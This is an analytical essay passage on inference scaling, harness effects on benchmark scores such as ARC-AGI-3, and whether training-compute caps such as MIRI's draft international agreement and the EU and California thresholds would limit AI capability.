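A more recent paper, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), matches public test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main tests cover graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics, difficult exam questions from many subjects, and reasoning about long documents. The paper divides the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the models wrote, then averages the ten best scores in each band.

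Scores rose with the number of tokens a model used and then levelled off. With the same number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher, and so did newer models. Newer models could also usually use more tokens before their scores levelled off, but returns diminished in every period.

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving a factor of ten in training costs about 1.4 orders of magnitude in inference, or a factor of 25. His own figures give a smaller number. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The difference is

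$$\log_{10}\frac{1{,}600{,}000}{111{,}300}\approx\log_{10}14.4\approx1.16$$

orders of magnitude. A cost of 1.4 orders would have required about 2.8 million tokens. Both figures fall within the range of one to two orders that Villalobos and Atkinson expected, so his general conclusion survives the correction.

Even the corrected figure is less precise than it looks. Each group of models spans half an order of magnitude of training compute, so models from the two groups could differ in compute by a factor of 3 to 30. The training compute figures for most closed models are outside estimates.

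Token counts are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, because a larger model does more arithmetic per token. By a standard recipe, a developer with ten times as much training compute would make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text. If the models in these groups followed that recipe, the smaller model would need 14 times as many tokens as the larger one but only about four and a half times as much arithmetic.

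A bigger problem for the elicitation debate is that the data mostly compare different models, so the weights change along with the number of tokens. Models that write long answers have often had special training in reasoning, which may explain part of the rise in their scores. Some of the levelling off could come from weaker models that write at length without making progress. The curves show what the best available models achieved with different numbers of tokens, and a single model given more and more tokens might follow quite a different curve.

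The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, which search loops depend on. Villalobos and Atkinson found their largest trade-offs between training and run-time compute with repeated sampling. A model's single answers could therefore stop improving as they get longer, while a search loop around the same model keeps finding better ones.

### Two models with fixed weights

One of Ruiloba Portilla's comparisons does hold the weights fixed. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger model took about nine times as much training compute. Users can set how much either model reasons before it answers. If a model scores s_low with t_low tokens on the low setting and s_high with t_high tokens on the high one, its gain from a tenfold increase in tokens is

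$$\beta=\frac{s_{\text{high}}-s_{\text{low}}}{\log_{10}t_{\text{high}}-\log_{10}t_{\text{low}}}.$$

The larger model scored higher at every token budget tested. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much from extra tokens as the smaller model did. On tau2-bench, where a model must use tools and talk to a simulated customer, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that extra reasoning helps the larger model more on harder tests, while the smaller one can make good use of it on easier tests.

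The ratio of 5.15 could come from small gains. It would be about the same if the smaller model gained one point from ten times as many tokens and the larger gained five, or if they gained 5 and 26. Two effort settings are also too few to show whether either model's score was about to level off. But the comparison is good evidence that the benefit of extra reasoning depends on the weights, since each model's weights stayed the same while its effort changed.

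### Changing the harness or changing the model

In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. The test consists of simple puzzle games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with human players.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations. The table shows the scores and costs at each reasoning-effort setting, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

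| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, the last three increases in effort added about 16, 5 and 3 points. These shrinking gains don't show that Astra was approaching its limit, though on their own they might reasonably suggest it, because the same weights scored 96.7% in the other harness with no reasoning effort.

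The better harness, the Provider Adapter, also used 49% fewer tokens in total when both harnesses solved a game at the same effort setting. The improvement therefore differs from the usual case of inference replacing training, in which a user gets a better answer from the same weights by using more computation.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains a similar improvement in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before the next one. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models,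 but ARC Prize's results for Astra make the explanation more credible.

The adapter gave Astra no information about the games, only better access to its own earlier reasoning. After OpenAI published its results for Sol, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said he accepts general-purpose settings available to every user but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. His distinction is similar to asking whether a scaffold's author could have written it without being able to do the task. By that test, Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% looks mostly like elicitation, although the harness still supplied memory that the model needed to play well.

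Training made a large difference too. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which credits the new model with the effect of the new harness.

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses the opposite design, keeping the budget fixed and changing the model. Its 68 problems come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of questions that were still open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems, including GPT-6 Astra, which solved two problems (3%).

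A score of two is too small to measure the value of better training with any precision. If two equally good models solved two problems between them, a given one of them would have solved both about a quarter of the time. Equal dollar budgets also buy different amounts of computation, because companies charge different prices for their models.

Epoch AI reports that people and AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems, so at least 15 of those that Astra failed to solve in these runs can be solved. The failures may have come from Astra's weights, the budget, the software around it or bad luck. Running Astra again with more money or different software would help to separate these explanations.

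ARC Prize's comparison measures how a harness affects one model, while Epoch AI's compares different models in one setting. A shared setting can suit some models much better than others, as the old ARC-AGI-3 harness did. The most informative experiment would run several models in several harnesses, each with several budgets. The gpt-oss comparison is a very small version of this, with two models and two levels of effort but only one harness.

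### What a plateau says about the ceiling

The model's weights are only one possible reason that a score stops rising with more inference. The test may have no harder questions left, or the method for choosing among answers may select wrong ones, as when a programming test accepts faulty programs. The harness may also be discarding something the model needs. Astra's results in the Standard harness seemed to be levelling off for this last reason.

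A plateau can even occur when the method would work perfectly well with a larger budget. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems and a perfect checker. The model solves an easy problem once in ten attempts and a hard one once in a million. The expected score would be:

| Attempts per problem | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
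| 10,000,000 | 100% |

The score rises by less than one percentage point between 50 and 10,000 attempts. This is good evidence that another few thousand attempts would waste money, but a researcher who stopped there would be wrong to conclude that the model could not solve the hard problems.

Ruiloba Portilla suggests that if the trend in his data continues, each amount of training compute will have a limit on what inference can add, and only more training will raise it. Such limits may well exist, but his data don't establish them, because a different harness might get more from the same weights, as it did with Astra. The Hex experiments also found the reverse, that beyond a certain level of play, a larger network no longer helped without a longer search at inference.

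Even when a model's score stops rising with more run-time effort, its capability ceiling may be higher. The plateau is stronger evidence of a limit in the weights if the model levels off at about the same score in several quite different harnesses and a better-trained model scores well above that in all of them. The better model's results would show that neither the test nor the harnesses made a higher score impossible.

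Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that there is no ceiling on what the same weights can do, because a score that high leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. On the Erdős problems, which leave plenty of room, Astra scored 3%.

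## Whether a training cap still limits what AI systems can do

A training cap limits AI systems only indirectly, by limiting the weights that people can build systems around. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft cap detailed enough to test whether such an indirect limit works. Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. They aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, though Scher and colleagues accepted in 2025 that neither was ready to sign.

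### The proposed thresholds

The draft sets different rules for different amounts of training computation.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers must declare the run first, and inspectors from both the US and China must approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

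These limits are low. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation and gpt-oss-120b about five times as much, and neither was the best model of its time. To enforce the limits, the agreement would put every large group of AI chips in a monitored facility. Anyone could still keep up to 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

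Only computation that changes a model's weights counts towards the limits. People could run permitted models as much as they liked, provided that inspectors could confirm the chips weren't training anything. It is less clear whether they could develop better frozen-weight methods, such as a much better general-purpose search loop. The draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues' commentary says this includes new algorithms for inference. But their definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting and anything else that doesn't change the weights.

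Existing laws also base their thresholds on training, although they impose duties on developers instead of banning large models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An explanatory passage in the Act counts pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so the total includes inference only if it contributes to the model before release. California's 2025 law SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and includes later fine-tuning. A 2023 US executive order also used 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under all of these rules, a model below the threshold stays below it no matter how much computation people use to run it.

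The argument that a cap like MIRI's would still limit AI systems depends on four claims:

1. The cap determines which weights can exist.
2. Any set of weights has a finite capability ceiling within a given budget.
3. Regulators can estimate that ceiling when they set the cap.
4. Nothing that frozen models produce leads to better weights under the cap.

If all four are true, regulators can choose a cap low enough that nobody can build a dangerous system on a permitted model.

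### Models the cap does not reach

A cap can't remove weights that already exist. By Scher and colleagues' count, 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP existed in mid-2025, and anyone could download many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models because there is no feasible way to stop them. If countries adopted it now, GPT-6 Astra would also stay in use. With the cap in place, the most capable systems would probably be scaffolds around older, larger models, and regulators could learn little about them from the capability ceiling of a 10²⁴ model.

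Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to act early. They say that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, or one that could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Their draft mainly controls training because they judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to need broader controls.

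The cap limits the computation used to train a new model, but the same computation can produce better weights as training methods improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and adds that newer data suggest a much faster rate. It expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. Even at the slower rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then produce a model that would have needed 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. The restrictions on research are meant to stop this progress once the agreement is in force. A single discovery could reduce the necessary computation as much as years of gradual improvement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced it by a factor of about 7.

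A new model could also learn from an older one that is above the cap. For example, a 10²⁴ FLOP model distilled from Astra's worked solutions could be much better than one trained only on ordinary text. Inspectors would have a chance to stop this in runs above 10²² FLOP, because developers would have to show them the training data and use only approved techniques. Developers would not have to do either for smaller runs.

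In 2025, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos wrote about legal loopholes in training thresholds, such as fine-tuning a model, reusing it or expanding it into a larger one, which give a developer a more capable model for less counted computation. The MIRI draft closes the most obvious of these by limiting further training to 10²³ FLOP. But the limit applies to a training run, and the draft doesn't define when one run ends and another begins. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each on the same model would add up to nine times the limit. Scher and colleagues refer elsewhere to total training FLOP, so they probably intend to add the runs together, but a treaty would need to state this.

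### The budget around the weights

Almost by definition, a model with fixed weights has a finite ceiling within a fixed budget, because the budget allows only a finite number of attempts and one of the possible results must be the best. The difficulty for a regulator is that a training cap fixes the weights but does not limit the budget.

A ban on large training runs might even increase the computing power available for inference, because the data centres that now train new models could run old ones instead. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a leading model can run millions of copies of it afterwards. The MIRI draft would allow the US and China to limit the production of new chips, and would require chips to be switched off if inspectors couldn't verify their use. Both measures could slow the growth of inference, but Scher and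 colleagues included the production limit to stop a country from building up enough chips to develop superintelligence quickly after leaving the agreement, and the switch-off rule to prevent prohibited uses such as large training runs.

Developers could also design models for heavy inference without exceeding the cap. By a standard approximation, training takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model with 90 billion weights on 1.8 trillion tokens, or one with 9 billion weights on 18 trillion. The smaller model would probably be somewhat worse at a single attempt, but it would need only a tenth of the arithmetic per token at inference. With a good evaluator, ten attempts by the smaller model might be more useful than one by the larger. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers are already moving in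 this direction, with models shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute.

In work he did during a MIRI fellowship, he nevertheless defends training thresholds and concludes that training still limits what a model can do. His results are good evidence that the weights matter a great deal, but weaker evidence of a firm limit, because a better harness or repeated sampling might take a model past the plateaus he found.

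His cost figures also show how quickly a ceiling can rise if a regulator defines the budget in dollars. The cost of reaching a given score on a collection of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year. This estimate is very unstable. Another way of averaging gives a factor of 32,000, or 27 without one outlying series. Much of the fall came from newer models, whose development a cap and a ban on research would slow. But even if costs fell much more slowly, a search too expensive for a university this year might be affordable in a few years.

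Budgets also differ from one user to another. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, divide the gains that don't come from the base model into three main kinds. Inference gain comes from more computation at run time. Systems gain comes from additions such as tools and scaffolds. Asset gain comes from resources that the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data on software flaws. A developer could therefore test a model with every public tool and still not know what an intelligence agency could do with it.

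They consider the objection that the base model remains the main constraint, and they concede that many of the most impressive scaffolds were built around models at or near the frontier. One example is Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model tools for examining code and found a previously unknown security flaw. They reply that even if the best models still set the upper limit, cheaper methods let more people reach a dangerous level below it.

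How much this reply counts against a cap depends on what the cap is for. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, so it cares most about the highest level of capability anyone can reach. If the base model still largely determines that level, a cap could work even if thousands of people get better results from permitted models. A government worried about criminals breaking into hospital computers would care much more about what those thousands of people can do.

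A training cap can also limit how often an ability is used without removing it. Ord points out that if a system needs 100 times as much inference to do a task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. A hostile state might still afford one expensive attack but would have more trouble running thousands at once.

### Predicting the ceiling when setting the cap

MIRI admits that it doesn't know how much training would be dangerous. It describes its choice of 10²⁴ FLOP as "taking a gamble" that nobody could train a superintelligence below this limit with the methods available when the agreement begins. The formulas companies use to predict the results of larger training runs, known as scaling laws, predict how well a model will guess the next token, which is hard to translate into what it will be able to do. They also assume that the algorithms and data quality stay the same.

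A regulator would also have to allow for methods that leave the weights unchanged but haven't been invented yet. Goemans and colleagues mention a new way of using inference compute that let Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, perform about as well as o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model. Anyone who tested Qwen3-4B before that method came out could not have included it.

It is easier to estimate what a capped model would need to match one slightly above the cap. Suppose the capped model is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and the other with 10²⁵. Based on the science test in Ruiloba Portilla's data, the smaller model would need about 14 times as many tokens but only about 4.5 times as much computation, so a task that costs $20 with the larger model would cost about $90 with the smaller one.

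The extra $70 per task would matter little to someone with only a few important tasks. If the larger training run costs $10 million and the smaller one $1 million, a user would have to do nearly 130,000 of these tasks before the extra cost exceeded the savings in training. This assumes that the smaller model can do the task.

The table repeats the calculation for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming that matching each further tenfold increase in training compute takes the same factor increase in inference. The first row is in tokens and the others are in inference compute.

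| Basis for the estimate | To match 10²⁵ FLOP | To match 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla's science test | 14 times | 210 times |
| Ord's rule of thumb | 27 times | 720 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end | 10 times | 100 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The figures for 10²⁶ are much less reliable than those for 10²⁵. The estimates for a single tenfold step already differ by up to ten times, and repeating the step makes them differ by up to a hundred times. The exchange rate can also change with the level of skill, as it did in the experiments on Hex. A more basic problem is that the figure of 14 comes from a score that both groups of models could reach, but people would want a 10²⁶ model mainly for tasks that smaller models fail. For some of those tasks, even unlimited inference may not be enough.

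The extrapolation could also greatly underestimate the smaller model. With an exact evaluator, a search loop might find the answer after a few hundred cheap attempts, and a better harness might reduce the number of tokens needed, as Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. A regulator who concluded from the table that matching a 10²⁶ model was too expensive could therefore be badly wrong.

In Ord's example, extra inference makes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above both the European and the American thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla thinks his results slightly weaken Ord's worry, and I agree for performance in general. But they weaken it much less for tasks with a reliable evaluator, where repeated attempts help most.

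### When frozen systems help to train new models

A frozen model can't change its own weights, but its output may help someone produce better ones. Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve found a faster way to organise some of the matrix multiplication used to train Gemini, which sped up that part of the work by 23% and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself ran on versions of Gemini, so frozen models slightly sped up the training of their successors.

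This saving would have almost no effect on a cap. The computer does the same arithmetic in less time, so the FLOP count stays the same and the developer can't fit any more training below the limit. For someone training secretly on 16 chips, a 1% saving would shorten the two years needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP by about a week. A search loop that found a training method needing half as many operations would weaken the cap far more, because everyone could then do twice as much useful training under it.

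The MIRI draft would prohibit research into such methods, but inspectors might struggle to detect it. They would rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and checks for large training runs. A search loop running in a monitored data centre would look like ordinary inference. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work.

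The results of a search can also become training data. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's system for the board game Go. As Ord describes, it began with a network that judged positions and suggested moves. A search program used this network thousands of times to look ahead, and found better moves than the network could suggest alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the results of the search, which made the next search better. This cycle repeated over 4.9 million games.

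The best human Go players had ratings in the low 3,000s. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, so the network had learned to play at a professional level without looking ahead. Its weights were random at first, and training had added much of what the search found to them.

Ord thinks the same process might work for language models, but he warns that it could soon stop producing improvements, need ever larger models or work only in fields such as mathematics where a program can check the answers. Ruiloba Portilla thinks this process threatens thresholds more seriously than inference alone. He argues that smaller models and falling prices have made the necessary training data much cheaper to produce, although he can't tell from his data whether companies are doing this.

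A training cap would cover part of this process. The MIRI draft counts any step that adjusts the weights as training and specifically includes repeated self-play, so its limits would cover AlphaGo Zero's method. The draft is less clear about a company that runs a frozen model for a year, saves its best solutions and later trains another model on them. The later training would count, but the year of inference apparently wouldn't, because it didn't adjust any weights.

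The uncounted computation could be very large. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts for every solution that passes a test, and a developer then trains a model of the same size on the solutions that pass. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it, so the search would use about 330 times as much computation as the training. A training run of 10²³ FLOP, the limit for an existing model, could then use the results of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of search, which is 33 times the most training computation the draft allows for any model.

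Including the computation used to generate training data in the total, as the EU's AI Act does, would close much of this gap. The rule would be harder to apply to data that was first produced for another purpose. For example, a mathematics department might run a search loop to prove theorems and publish the proofs, and a developer might train on them years later. Counting the computation behind every document on the internet would be impossible.

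### Ways to strengthen the cap

The simplest remedy is a larger safety margin. Suppose a regulator thinks that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by today's methods would be dangerous even without a scaffold. If training methods improve by a factor of three a year for two years, and a scaffold is worth another factor of 20, the cap would have to be

$$\frac{10^{26}}{9\times 20}\approx 5.6\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP},$$

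a little over half the limit in the MIRI draft. The factor of 20 is the upper end of the usual range that Davidson and colleagues found in 2023. If Ord's rule held over a 10,000-fold increase in inference, the scaffold would be worth about 630 instead, and the cap would have to be about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. That is close to the point where the draft only begins to require approval.

Lowering the cap to add a safety margin is easy to enforce because it changes only one number. But nobody knows how large the margin needs to be, and a very low cap would prevent many useful models. MIRI accepts this loss and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake. The comparison fits existing models less well, because lowering the cap does not affect them.

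Limits on inference would cover both old and new models. Goemans and colleagues discuss how cloud companies could help, such as by checking customers' identities, scanning some uses for signs of misuse and looking for unusual amounts of computation. They doubt that all of this would be legal or commercially viable. An unusual amount of computation is also weak evidence of misuse, since a long search for a new drug might look much like a long search for a security flaw. They think the methods would work best together, for example if a sudden rise in computation and a warning about dangerous content led to a closer check.

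Monitoring large data centres would still miss a lot of inference. The MIRI draft exempts groups of up to 16 H100s because training a prohibited model on them would take so long. But 16 H100s could run a downloaded model such as gpt-oss-120b, which uses about 5 billion of its weights for each token and so needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for training, they could generate nearly 50 trillion tokens a year. Inference usually uses chips less efficiently, but even at a tenth of that speed they could make almost 500 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each in a year. That is enough for a large search. FunSearch needed only about a million samples, though its samples were much shorter.

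Ord has a more general objection to including inference in a threshold. Training thresholds regulate the model itself as a dangerous object, which a government can identify before anyone uses it. A threshold that included inference would regulate particular uses, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

Ord suggests keeping the high training threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models that have had extra training to benefit from long reasoning. This would regulate the model without requiring anyone to monitor each use. He admits that the rules would be more complicated and less clear-cut. The lower threshold would also be less selective now than when he proposed it, because so many leading models receive this kind of training that it might apply to nearly all of them.

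Repeated evaluation avoids relying on a single prediction of future scaffolds. Scher and colleagues want the agreement's technical body to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much better at something important. The head of that body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the US and China approved it. The testing powers also have a gap, because the relevant article covers models from training runs declared under the agreement, while the most capable models would often be ones that developers had trained before it.

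Goemans and colleagues think developers should ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" This is close to the budget reading of latent ability, and it is a much better question for a regulator than what a model can do in general. For example, a test might give a small team of programmers $100,000 of computing and three months. Later tests could use newer scaffolds and lower prices.

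Retesting a released model is more useful when its developer can still act on the results. A company that keeps its model's weights private can restrict access if a new scaffold makes the model dangerous. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, further testing can only warn people about the danger. The need for repeated testing is therefore a good reason to delay publishing weights, and testing after publication is a poor substitute for testing well beforehand.

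Rules for whole systems would make the company that builds a scaffold share responsibility for the resulting system. Goemans and colleagues would apply them to systems that are significantly more capable than their base models, particularly in fields such as coding and cybersecurity, but not to most language-learning apps or customer service chatbots. A company selling an automated hacking tool might have to test the complete product even if the model inside it had already passed its own tests. Such rules would directly address the capability a scaffold adds, but regulators would first have to find the few systems that need them among a huge number of others.

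Such rules would mainly affect companies that want to sell their systems openly. Goemans and colleagues describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that in 2025 built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A group like that would not submit its scaffold for testing, and anyone who obtained a copy could use it with another model.

For this reason, Goemans and colleagues also recommend making society harder to attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening makes it harder to get the material needed to make a dangerous design, whether the design came from a banned model, an old model in a new scaffold or a person working alone.
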